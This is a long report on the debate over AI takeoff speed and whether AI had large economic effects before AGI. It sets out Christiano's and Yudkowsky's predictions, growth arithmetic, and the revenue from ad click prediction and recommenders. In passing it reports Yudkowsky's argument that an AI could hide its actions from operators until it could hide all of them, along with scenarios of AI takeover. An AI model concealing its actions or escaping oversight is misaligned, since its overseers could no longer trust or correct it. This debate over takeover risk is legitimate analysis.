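# Did AI have a large economic impact before AGI, as gradualists predicted?

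## What is the dispute about AI's economic impact before AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Many people who study the risks of AI expect AGI to change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They call the transition from AI having modest influence to having overwhelming influence the "takeoff", and they disagree about how much AI will affect the economy before AGI. Gradualists expect weaker AI systems to have already transformed the economy by the time AGI arrives. People who hold the discontinuity view expect AI's impact to stay small compared with AGI's until AI reaches a threshold, and then to jump.

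The argument goes back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on a blog. Hanson expected a long transition like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with each invention making the next one easier. Yudkowsky expected it to take between hours and a few years. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) recounts the debate and notes that Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), later took up the gradualist side. Christiano made his case in the 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". Yudkowsky responded to it in detail in September 2021, and the two then debated it in a long chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

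People on both sides often call the gradualist view "slow takeoff" and its rival "fast takeoff". These names are misleading, because in Christiano's "slow" world AI matters more, and sooner, relative to the arrival of AGI, and change can still be frighteningly fast. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, distinguish how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact on the world grows. Economic statistics are direct evidence about impact but only indirect evidence about capabilities,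 because obstacles can keep a capable system from being used.

### Why the answer mattered

Both sides cared about economic growth because it would affect how much warning the world would get. If AI has a huge economic impact first, governments, companies and the public will see that something enormous is under way, and researchers can test safety methods on systems somewhat weaker than the dangerous ones. Alexander adds a drawback, which is that a gradual takeoff runs through ordinary politics and commerce, so no single actor can steer it. In a sudden takeoff, one project might control the whole process, but it would have to get its safety work right in advance, without trial and error, while most people still thought AGI was decades off.

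People's views on takeoff therefore shaped what work they thought was worth doing. Gradualists had reason to work on policy and on problems that industry would neglect, while people who expected a jump had reason to solve the technical problem early and alone. Yudkowsky has since put less weight on the question. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone whether it came quickly or slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the chance of a jump mainly as a reason to act soon.

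### The gradualist argument

Christiano's argument starts from the common observation that before anyone can build an excellent version of a technology, someone can build a slightly worse one. He concludes that there will be very powerful AI before there is incredibly powerful AI.

The argument depends mainly on the next step, that a slightly worse AI would have almost as much effect on growth and military strength. An AI that does most of a researcher's job, or does it at twice the cost, is still worth a great deal of money.

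Christiano argued that if a project can raise some sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half that sum and train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", because the owner would collect six months of absurd profits. Some investor will take that deal, and if this happens at each stage, AI will have a large impact before it has an overwhelming one.

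Competition also makes sudden leads rarer. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky kept returning to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that broke the trend in computer Go. Christiano replied that such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field that individual programmers had led. A technology is easier to improve when people have spent little on it. Once many well-funded groups are working on it, they have already made the easy improvements, so a newcomer gains less from one clever idea. The size of the AI industry is therefore evidence about takeoff.

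Some historical evidence supports the argument. Alexander lists Christiano's favored comparisons, including chess engines, ships, computers and world output, all of which improved fairly smoothly. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts also put the base rate of large technological discontinuities low, before examining reasons why AGI might be an exception.

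### The reply from thresholds

Yudkowsky accepts the first step but thinks it is nearly empty, because after any sudden takeoff someone will be able to find earlier systems that foreshadowed it. He disputes the second step, because a precursor can contain 95 percent of the technology and have far less than 10 percent of the impact. As an example, he asked which cryptocurrency had most of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and carried a tenth of its transactions. He also gave reasons specific to AI why early systems might have little impact. Regulation and other deployment friction (anything that delays the use of a capable system) could keep them off the market. An AI that could hide most of its actions from its operators would also have reason to do nothing suspicious until it could hide all of them.

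His best-known example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built under the stands of a Chicago sports ground in 1942. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) walks through the physics. When a uranium atom splits it releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. Call the average number of further splits *k*. One initial split then leads on average to

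1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

splits in all. If *k* is below 1 the sum comes to 1/(1 − *k*). At *k* = 0.9994 that is about 1,667, a large number but a finite one, and the radiation levels off. At *k* = 1.0006, the value Fermi reached, the sum has no limit. The radiation doubled every two minutes, and over the 28 minutes that Fermi let the pile run it rose about 16,000-fold, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* (2025), another page of the book's supplement. The two values of *k* differ by about a tenth of one percent, and no new kind of neutron appears between them.

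For AI, the counterpart of *k* would be the amount of further improvement that each improvement brings about once AI systems do the improving. The analogy is to a single pile passing from inert to self-sustaining. Readers sometimes take it to be about the atomic bomb's enormous power compared with earlier explosives, but AI Impacts points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this is a different discontinuity.

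Christiano answered that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. If the final system could explode in capability within a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and that explosion would have happened first. The pile partly supports this. Growth is slow just above *k* = 1, and the doubling time shortens as *k* rises, so someone who withdraws the control rod gradually sees slow growth before fast growth. But the safe range was narrow, and raising *k* by roughly another 0.65 percent would have made the reaction run away.

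So AI's economic impact before AGI depends largely on how quickly AI research passes through the region near its own threshold, compared with the months or years businesses need to put a new system to work. Yudkowsky thought this might take AI research a month, or an hour. Nobody in the exchange had measured it. Yudkowsky had conceded in 2008 that the analogy is inexact, because a neutron does the same thing every time, while each improvement to an AI has to be new.

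### Chimpanzees and humans

The other example is biological, and Christiano has called it the best argument against his view. Human and chimpanzee brains share the same main structures, though the human brain is three or four times larger and wired somewhat differently. The two lineages separated only about seven million years ago, yet humans can build nuclear plants and chimpanzees can't build anything close. Alexander calculates that if you scale the 500 million years since the Cambrian down to the span of AI research since the 1950s, seven million years becomes about one year. If AI followed the same course, a chimpanzee-level AI would add little to the economy, and a human-level one would arrive a year later.

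Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, which hardly draws on the ability to do science or pass on technology. When a process optimizes one trait, others can change abruptly because easy improvements in them have not yet been made. AI developers, by contrast, optimize directly for usefulness. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to have a sales department. Its sales leap when it opens one, but a company that cared about profit would never have gone without one.

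Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain made a vast range of new abilities possible. A brain that evolved for chipping handaxes was general enough for nuclear engineering. He concluded that small changes with such large effects do exist.

Christiano's reply seems to remove most of the example's force as a forecast, but it does not show that AI has no such step. The remaining question is whether developers will reliably find every simple and powerful change to their systems as soon as it becomes available, as one commenter asked in a discussion of Christiano's answer, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* Steven Byrnes thinks they are missing one now. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core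 that nobody has yet discovered, that the human brain proves it possible, and that an AI built on it would need remarkably little computing power to train. If he is right, a large industry selling language models could develop without leading to AGI.

### What counts as economic impact

Both sides spoke loosely of AI being worth a lot of money, which can be measured in several ways. *Gross domestic product* (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a year, and *gross world product* is the same figure for the world. *Value added* is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Adding it up across all firms gives GDP without counting anything twice. *Consumer surplus* is what users would have paid for something minus what they paid.

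In a hypothetical example, a household pays $240 a year for an AI subscription but would pay up to $600. The AI company spends $100 of the $240 on computing from another firm. A rival then releases an equally good product, which halves the price.

| Per subscriber, per year | Before the rival | After the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $240 | $120 |
| AI company's value added | $140 | $20 |
| Consumer surplus | $360 | $480 |

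The household has the same assistant throughout, but revenue has halved and the AI company's value added has almost vanished because the benefit has moved to the customer. Yudkowsky raised this point in 2021, after suggesting a bet on whether income from OpenAI's coding model Codex would grow smoothly or in jumps. He said that when sellers compete, they may earn much less than the value they create. Revenue can therefore understate AI's usefulness, but it can also overstate AI's contribution to GDP. If a translation agency buys the $240 subscription, the purchase is a business cost rather than a final sale, so GDP rises only to the extent that the agency's own output does.

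Companies often report *annualized revenue*, which is recent monthly or quarterly sales scaled up to a full year. A company that sells $20 million of subscriptions in one month has annualized revenue of $240 million, whether or not it goes on to earn that much. *Capital spending* is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, and it can far exceed revenue.

*Labor productivity* is output per hour worked. *Total factor productivity* is the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain, and economists estimate its growth by subtraction:

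productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labor's share × growth in hours)

Suppose output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and hours worked by 1 percent, with capital earning 40 percent of income. Labor productivity rises by about 2 percent. Total factor productivity rises by 3 − 1.6 − 0.6 = 0.8 percent, and the other 1.2 percentage points of labor productivity growth come from giving each worker more equipment. A country can therefore raise its labor productivity by building data centers, but its total factor productivity rises only if it produces more from the same capital and labor.

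### Whether AGI has already arrived

This report counts the language models and agents of late 2026 as pre-AGI AI. They beat specialists at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but AGI, as defined here, must be able to do virtually all cognitive work. Employers still rely on people for much of that work, especially for long projects where nobody can quickly check the result. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares named long-term memory and continuous learning as abilities that AI might still need.

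Some people say that AGI is already here, usually because their definition requires less breadth. If AGI had arrived by 2026, only the economic impact before it arrived would count in the gradualists' favor, and they would have to explain why the world economy had not been transformed first. Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what the term meant. When Christiano asked in 2021 what "AGI tech" was, Yudkowsky said it was whatever would end the world if someone scaled it far enough. Christiano wanted it to include, at the least, the use of AI to automate AI research.

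## What exactly did each side predict?

Christiano's most precise prediction, in the 2018 essay, was that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. Most of the other checkable statements come from September 2021, when he and Yudkowsky spent hours looking for something to bet on. They found very little, because they expected similar things until close to the end.

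### The doubling criterion

If output grows at a constant rate *g* and doubles in *n* years, then *g* = 2^(1/*n*) − 1. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, so the growth rates that matter, besides the ordinary one, are those that double output in eight, four, two and one years.

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
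| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

In 2021 Christiano put world growth at 3 to 4 percent a year. At 3 percent, output rises by less than 13 percent in four years, so doubling in four years takes about six times that growth rate. Growth does not have to be steady. If output grows by 8, 13, 22 and 35 percent in successive years, it just doubles over the four years, and Christiano is right if the first one-year doubling comes later. If growth instead runs at 3, 3, 4 and 10 percent and then jumps to 100 percent, output has risen by only 21 percent before the one-year doubling, and he is wrong.

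Christiano used output as his measure because he thought it was a good proxy for AI's other effects, including military ones. He expected AI to raise annual growth to perhaps 50 percent, and to 100 percent only years later.

Yudkowsky rejected the prediction. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he said he was happy to argue that no such four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, as long as an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the one-year doubling. He expected growth to stay at about 5 percent (his recollection of the current rate) until AI killed everyone within seconds, so nobody would be left to confirm his prediction from growth figures.

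In 2018 Christiano gave a 30 percent chance that the criterion would fail, which is what he meant by a fast takeoff. He had intended a fast takeoff to require a sharper acceleration than any in history, but AI Impacts found two apparent precedents in one dataset of world output. Both were from around the agricultural revolution, when output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano conceded the point, though he doubted the ancient figures.

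Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who joined the written discussion of the 2021 debate, put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 70 percent in the ordinary sense and about 85 percent by the doubling criterion. The second number is higher because a slow takeoff by that criterion requires that someone build AI that could double the economy, that businesses apply it widely, that regulators let them, and that nobody build superintelligence during the four years the doubling takes. Kokotajlo also argued that GDP is the wrong thing to measure.

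### When AI output triples every year

The criterion is easier to meet than it looks if AI output grows quickly from a small base. Christiano worked through the simplest case in a later comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. The post argues that AI could improve steadily and still barely affect GDP until it was close to transforming the world.

Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so that world output is just human output plus AI output. Set human output at 1 and hold it there, and let AI output be *x* at the start of a year and grow by a factor of *m* during it. World output doubles in that year if

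1 + *mx* = 2(1 + *x*), which gives *x* = 1/(*m* − 2).

If AI output triples every year, *x* is 1, so the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as all humans do. Four years earlier, AI produced 1/81 as much. Over those four years, world output rose from about 1.01 to 2 times human output, which is slightly less than a doubling, but a little ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so Christiano's criterion is just met.

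If AI output quadruples every year, *x* is one half. World output has then grown by about 50 percent in the four years before the one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as fast. If AI output grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, world output has nearly tripled in those four years, and the takeoff is clearly slow. The boundary between the two views is therefore close to a tripling of AI output each year. Christiano thought AI output was growing faster than that when he wrote the comment.

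He therefore raised his odds of a fast takeoff to 40 to 50 percent. Nearly all of that probability was for scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast, and he gave less than 10 percent to a truly abrupt jump. He also listed reasons why the simple model is too fast, mainly that people and AI produce more together than they would in total separately, which spreads the transition out. He thought the most important factor was how much AI would earn before it became transformative, and he considered a slow takeoff very likely if revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars before then.

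He added that the takeoff would probably be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending on the value assigned to AI research done by AI. This ambiguity weakens the criterion, which was meant to settle an argument.

Whether Christiano's criterion is met also depends on when AGI arrives. In the 2021 discussion, he agreed that if AGI came within ten years, takeoff would be very fast, perhaps about a year, with no time for big, broad effects on the economy first. For example, if the first one-year doubling began in January 2030, world output would need to have doubled in the four years from January 2026. If it grew by 3 percent in 2026, it would have to grow by about 25 percent in each of the next three years. Anyone who expects AGI before 2030 should therefore expect the criterion to fail, no matter how much money AI companies are making.

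### The statements on record

Christiano and Yudkowsky continued the debate on September 20 and 21, 2021, joined by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The researcher Carl Shulman then added his own forecasts in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. The table lists the main statements from these conversations, along with the 2018 criterion and Kokotajlo's odds. The participants use "the end" to mean the point when AI takes over or destroys the world.

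| Who | What | By when | Testable in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | World output doubles over four years before it doubles in one | Before the first one-year doubling | Only near AGI |
| Kokotajlo | 85% chance that this criterion fails | Same | Only near AGI |
| Christiano | World output grows by 10% in a year ("very likely") | Before the end | Could come true at any time, can fail only at the end |
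| Christiano | Google spends hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research | Some years before the end | Yes, for the spending |
| Christiano | AI investment, and probably revenue, reach trillions of dollars | Before the end | Yes, for progress toward it |
| Christiano | Speculative valuations finance AI research worth a significant share of world output | Before the end | Yes, for progress toward it |
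| Christiano | AI hardware and software make up 10–20% of GDP | When AI takes over its own improvement | Only near AGI |
| Christiano | A coding product starts below $10 million a year, then doubles annually | From 2021 onward | Yes |
| Christiano | Nvidia loses its markup and its shares lag other AI-exposed companies | "Over the coming years" | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | World GDP stays on trend | Until the end | Could fail at any time, can come true only at the end |
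| Yudkowsky | True self-driving cars built with the final technology are still awaiting approval | At the end | Only near AGI |
| Yudkowsky | A big jump in AI income is likeliest in a lightly regulated niche | No date | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | Companion chatbots could be a hundred-billion-dollar industry | About 2031, if there is no AGI | Partly |
| Shulman | Use of AI chips keeps growing at enormous rates, and buyers gain more than they pay | No date | Yes, though the gain is hard to measure |

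Hardly any of these predictions has a deadline. The one clear exception was a bet about mathematics. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano settled on about 8 percent. He said that a gold medal could come well before any massive economic impact, so the bet tests their views on how AI's abilities improve but provides little evidence about the economy.

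### Christiano's boom

Christiano gave his largest numbers when Yudkowsky asked about a world in which things "feel crazy" less than four years before the end. Christiano said that by crazy he meant something like Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Chip manufacturing would expand so fast that it bid up the price of its inputs, and investors would push AI companies' valuations high enough to pay for research on the scale of the world economy. He estimated that the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he was betting on "something more like trillions".

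He expected investors to pay mainly in the hope of future profit, though he thought revenue would probably also be in the trillions. He thought annual revenue could easily reach a few hundred billion dollars just from redirecting the research that technology companies already did.

These sums mattered to Christiano because he thought nobody could repeat AlphaGo's jump in an industry that had already invested trillions. When Yudkowsky asked why it had to be trillions, Christiano agreed that hundreds of billions would already make it hard for one company to pull ahead. But he said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if people went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in all of history to spending $1 trillion in a single year. Heavy spending is therefore better evidence for his view if it built up over several years.

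The boom Christiano described did not have to reach every household. He said that Google was already about 1 percent of the US economy, and that in his scenario Google and its peers would be more like 10 to 20 percent. In Christiano and colleagues, he gave the same range for the share of GDP that would go to making and researching AI hardware and software by the time AI took over its own improvement. He thought it very likely that companies would mostly apply AI to making better chips and better AI. Yudkowsky kept bringing up housing and healthcare, but Christiano considered them slow sectors that hardly anyone expected to lead the boom.

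He also expected AI to speed up AI research gradually. At some point, people and AI together would make the whole field progress twice as fast as before. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He said he would have been wrong if human gatekeepers slowed the field so much that this never happened.

It surprised him when research on a single product produced something worth far more than the research cost. A return of ten times the cost would not surprise him in a case picked out for its success, but a project that spent $1 billion and then earned $100 billion a year would. He thought that if an AI could end the world out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should also appear out of nowhere, and he expected neither. In the comments on Yudkowsky and Christiano, he predicted more generally that almost all AI profits would come from areas that had been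 almost as profitable in recent years.

He used OpenAI's Codex as a test case. He called it close to useless in 2021 and guessed that its income would rise quickly to some level below $10 million a year, then double annually. If it reached $10 million in 2022, doubling each year would bring it to $160 million in 2026. He made a similar forecast for machine translation, which he valued at about $100 million a year and expected to grow closer to twofold than tenfold annually.

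A product that grew far faster than this would support the idea that AI has large economic effects before AGI, but it would count against Christiano's claim that value grows smoothly. He predicted both a large industry and a fairly smooth path to it.

He applied the same thinking to Nvidia, which makes the graphics chips (GPUs) that most AI developers use. He believed Nvidia could sell its chips for about ten times their cost because competitors had not yet had much reason to catch up. He expected them to catch up once enough money was at stake, and he expected buyers to eventually move away from GPUs. He had already lost one version of this bet over the previous year, when he moved money from Nvidia into other chip companies and they rose 50 percent while Nvidia rose 70 percent. He said he liked the bet even more for the next year. Yudkowsky made no prediction on this.

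### What Yudkowsky expected and what he allowed

Yudkowsky expected world GDP to stay on trend because it is the sum of many small things. Each product passes through a chain of steps, and speeding up one step does little when the others still limit output. He pointed out that people could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that designed one in an hour would barely change when patients got it. He thought an AGI could escape these limits by building its own economy, and would then no longer need anybody's approval.

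His self-driving car example follows from this. In it, the company that ended the world could have used the same technology to build a car that truly drove itself, and regulators would have approved the car a few years later if people had survived. Christiano replied that self-driving cars would probably be common by then anyway.

Yudkowsky thought AI could earn a lot of money before AGI. He said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would pick something relatively unregulated, such as Codex or "anime waifus", his name for companion chatbots. He would be only mildly surprised if AI were a big deal in ten years without AGI. In that case, he could imagine self-driving cars approved in many countries, a far better Codex, and companion chatbots that caused a loud moral panic and brought in a hundred billion dollars. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated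 for five years, or if lots of programmers adopted it within two.

Yudkowsky's view was consistent with a wide range of outcomes, so his most definite remark is especially useful. After Christiano described trillions in investment and probably trillions in revenue, Yudkowsky said it all sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought investment could rise that quickly only if AI could make huge profits in some way that bureaucracies did not effectively forbid. His example was chatbots persuading hundreds of millions of susceptible people to give away much of their income, but he said this was not what he mainly expected.

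He qualified the remark about an hour later. He wrote that there might be a trillion dollars in what looked like AI research, and the system that ended the world could still be a weird prototype outside it. The next day he added that AGI might even come out of a gold rush with dozens of competitors, though that sounded to him less like the history of technology.

So a trillion dollars of AI investment doesn't clearly refute Yudkowsky. Trillions of dollars in revenue from many industries would be much harder for him to explain. He understood Christiano to be predicting improvement across the whole economy, and he contrasted this with Bitcoin, which had reached a trillion-dollar valuation by staying out of regulators' reach. By his own account, how widely AI revenue is spread matters as well as how large it is.

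Yudkowsky was similarly careful about growth. When Christiano proposed a bet on world output growing by 10 percent in a year, Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. He thought 10 percent would otherwise be hard to reach, unless perhaps someone used AI to flood Twitter with persuasive posts in favor of building more housing. He said his model allowed for such growth, but that it would sound much more like Christiano's story coming true. At 10 percent a year, output doubles in a little over seven years, so one such year would be an early sign of the eight-year doubling that Christiano expected along the way.

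### Shulman's forecast

Shulman thought that broadly human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion in under a year. But he expected a lot of economic value to "leak out" beforehand, from systems that reasoned worse than people but had other advantages, such as vastly more experience. In Shulman and Yudkowsky, he went through the US economy sector by sector to argue that regulation would not block all the large gains.

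His most concrete forecast was about chips. Investors already valued Nvidia at more than twice as much as Intel, and he noted that Nvidia would need further "crazy growth" to justify the price. He expected that kind of growth in AI chip use, though he thought another producer might overtake Nvidia. He also expected spending on larger models to keep rising, but more slowly than when a model cost less than $1 million.

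Yudkowsky found a boom in AI chips more plausible than a boom in GDP. He thought it was arguably happening already, and that companies could profitably use enormous numbers of chips on the fringes of the economy while the rest stayed much the same. He said his worldview "permits but does not mandate" strange and powerful uses of AI in the last couple of years before the end. He could also believe that companies would take customer service they had already outsourced and give it to chatbots that did it worse. A boom in chips would therefore support Shulman's forecast without counting much against Yudkowsky's, unless the buyers were using the chips to change how large parts of the economy work.

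### Why so little could settle the argument early

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, tried to sum up the disagreement the next day. He concluded that Yudkowsky could not really make a bet that would resolve before the world ended, because the two sides agreed on almost everything that would happen until then. Yudkowsky similarly explained that he expected business as usual until the world ended sharply, while Christiano expected smooth growth until the growth itself ended the world, and that both of them forecast the next few years by extending straight lines.

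This frustrated Christiano, who said that Yudkowsky should not later claim events had proved him right if he had no different predictions for the near future. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano publish his own view of the next five years and take the credit if it came true. Both points seem fair. Christiano named more quantities that people could check, and he took more risk of being visibly wrong.

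Ordinary GDP growth is hard to interpret without knowing when AGI will arrive. If AGI is still decades away, both men would expect the world economy to be growing at about 3 percent in 2026. If AGI is only a year or two away, the same growth rate leaves almost no time for Christiano's four-year doubling to happen first.

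## Was AI already economically large before chatbots?

Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer, was a big business well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google and Facebook used it to choose which ads to show, and Netflix used it to suggest what to watch. Businesses that depended on it took in roughly $300 billion to $400 billion in 2021, but they would have taken in most of that with cruder methods. Machine learning itself probably added between $15 billion and $100 billion a year. Even that is doubtful evidence for the gradualists' view, because each system could do only one narrow job.

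### How an ad auction uses predictions

Advertisers usually pay a search engine only when somebody clicks, so an ad that nobody clicks earns the search engine nothing, however high the bid. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) described how Google dealt with this. For each search, an auction decides which candidate ads appear, in what order and at what price. Its two main inputs for each ad are the advertiser's bid and a model's estimate of the chance of a click.

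The model was simple. It held a weight for each feature of the search and the ad, such as a word in the ad's text. It added up the weights of the features present to get a score *s*, and turned the score into a probability:

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*))

Google then compared the prediction with what the user did. If the model had predicted a 15.3 percent chance of a click and the user clicked, the system raised the relevant weights in proportion to the error, 0.847. If the user did not click, it lowered them in proportion to 0.153. Google's model had billions of weights and made billions of predictions a day.

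Anil, Gadanho and colleagues (2022), in *On the Factory Floor*, give the example of a search for "yarn for sale", where one shop's ad might have a 15.3 percent chance of a click and another's 10.4 percent. Suppose there is room for one ad. The first shop bids $1.00 per click, the second bids $1.40, and each bid equals what a click is worth to that shop. The auction ranks ads by bid times predicted click probability:

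- First shop: $1.00 × 0.153 = $0.153
- Second shop: $1.40 × 0.104 = $0.1456

The first shop wins despite its lower bid. Under the usual rules, called a generalized second-price auction, it pays just enough to keep its place, about $0.95 per click ($0.1456/0.153).

A cruder model might give both ads the average, 12.85 percent. The higher bid would then win, and the second shop would pay $1.00 per click.

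| Per 1,000 searches | Cruder model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | Second shop | First shop |
| Clicks | 104 | 153 |
| Search engine's revenue | $104.00 | $145.60 |
| Winning shop's profit | $41.60 | $7.40 |
| Total value of the clicks | $145.60 | $153.00 |

The better model raises the search engine's revenue by 40 percent but the total value of the clicks by only 5 percent. Most of the extra revenue comes out of the advertisers' profit. So a company can gain far more from better predictions than the economy does.

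A better prediction doesn't raise revenue in every auction, either. If both shops bid $1.00, the cruder model would pick a winner at random, and the search engine would earn about $128.50 per 1,000 searches. With the better model it would earn only $104, because the first shop would no longer have to pay as much to beat its rival. But errors usually cost the search engine money. *Deep Character-Level Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search* (2017) points out that a model that underrates an ad may keep it off the page, and the search engine then loses whatever the ad would have earned.

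### What companies reported about click prediction

Most published results report prediction errors, not dollars. McMahan and colleagues tracked how often their model ranked an unclicked ad above a clicked one. They considered a 1 percent cut in this error large, and letting the model learn at a different speed for each feature cut it by 11.2 percent. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a combination of two standard methods that beat either one alone by more than 3 percent. Facebook had over a million advertisers at the time.

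In the 2017 paper *Model Ensemble for Click Prediction in Bing Search Ads*, Microsoft engineers Ling, Deng and colleagues wrote that improving accuracy by just 0.1 percent would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. Microsoft's search advertising earned around $6 billion a year at the time, so this amounts to a revenue gain of at least 3 percent. That seems high, and the engineers were describing the value of their own work.

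The companies acted as if more accurate predictions were profitable. By 2022, Google was training its click-prediction model on more than 100 billion examples, and Anil and colleagues write that many dozens of engineers may work on a single model of this kind.

### What recommendations add

In *The Netflix Recommender System*, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) estimated that personalization and recommendations together saved Netflix more than $1 billion a year, mainly because fewer subscribers canceled. They gave no calculation. The estimate equals roughly 15 percent of Netflix's revenue that year, which was about $6.8 billion. They also reported that the recommender influenced about 80 percent of the hours people streamed.

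The 80 percent figure measures how much Netflix uses its recommender, and a much smaller share of viewing depends on it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model of what two million American users chose to watch to simulate other ways of filling the home page. Engagement would fall 16 percent with random suggestions, 12 percent if everyone saw the most popular titles, and 4 percent if Netflix went back to the type of algorithm it used ten years earlier.

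The losses are this small because people would have found many of the same titles anyway. Zielnicki and colleagues compared how likely people were to watch a title that Netflix recommended to them with how likely an average user was to watch it without a recommendation. They attributed 51 percent of the difference to Netflix recommending titles to people who already lean toward them, 42 percent to it picking the people a recommendation would sway most, and only 7 percent to the effect a recommendation would have on anybody.

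These are simulations, but Netflix has also run an experiment on 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025, reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026). One group kept the old recommender while the other received every improvement Netflix released. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37 percent and the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21 percent.

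At that pace, Netflix would need about three years to match the 4 percent gain estimated in the simulation for a decade of progress. Either progress has sped up, or the gains from successive improvements partly overlap. Both studies came from researchers Netflix employed or paid, but the experiment's random assignment makes its result hard to dispute.

Other researchers have compared personalized suggestions with impersonal ones. Zielnicki and colleagues list such studies at Google News, YouTube, Spotify and the furniture seller Wayfair, among others, and personalization increased consumption in all of them. In the Spotify experiment, which David Holtz and colleagues published in 2020, some users saw podcasts chosen based on their listening history and others saw podcasts popular with their demographic group. The personalized group streamed about 29 percent more podcasts. Some of that listening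 presumably replaced music, so Spotify as a whole gained less.

### What Facebook lost when Apple restricted tracking

In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused, and Facebook lost much of its information about which ads led to purchases. In February 2022, David Wehner, the finance chief of Facebook's parent company, Meta, told investors that the change would cost about $10 billion in revenue that year. That was around 8 percent of Meta's 2021 revenue of about $118 billion.

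Wehner's figure is Meta's own estimate, and Meta had an interest in blaming Apple for weak results. The missing data also made it harder for advertisers to check whether their ads worked, which is a separate problem from predicting clicks. And money that left Facebook could go to other sellers of advertising. On the other hand, Facebook kept its models and its data on what people did on its own apps, so losing all of its ability to predict would have cost it more than 8 percent.

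### What newer models add to Meta's advertising

Meta continues to report gains from larger models. According to the trade publication PPC Land, moving ads for apps to a newer architecture in the third quarter of 2025 raised conversions (purchases, installations and other actions that advertisers want) by nearly 3 percent. In tests on Instagram, a model that used more data and computing power raised conversions by more than 2 percent. Meta also reported a 14 percent rise in "ads quality" on Facebook, but this is an internal score that doesn't obviously translate into money.

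In the same quarter, advertisers were spending at a rate of $60 billion a year through Meta's fully automated ad tools, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. Most of them would have bought ads without the tools, so only a fraction of the $60 billion is new revenue.

A year later, Meta was growing even faster than these gains would suggest. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) put its advertising revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $63 billion, with 10 percent more ads shown than a year earlier and an average price 14 percent higher. Better models can raise both numbers by keeping people on the apps longer and making each ad more effective. New places to put ads can also raise them. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* listed these among the causes of growth in 2025, when Meta was expanding advertising on Threads and WhatsApp.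 The growth was also expensive. Meta (2026) reported that its costs rose by 68 percent and its operating income fell by 37 percent.

### Separating dependence from the increment

In 2021, the last full year before ChatGPT, Google earned about $209 billion from advertising and Meta about $115 billion, according to their annual reports. Amazon's advertising and Netflix's subscriptions each added around $30 billion, for a total of about $385 billion. For these four businesses, $300 billion to $400 billion is a fair range for revenue that depended on machine learning. A broader count would be higher because it would include Amazon's store and the big Chinese platforms.

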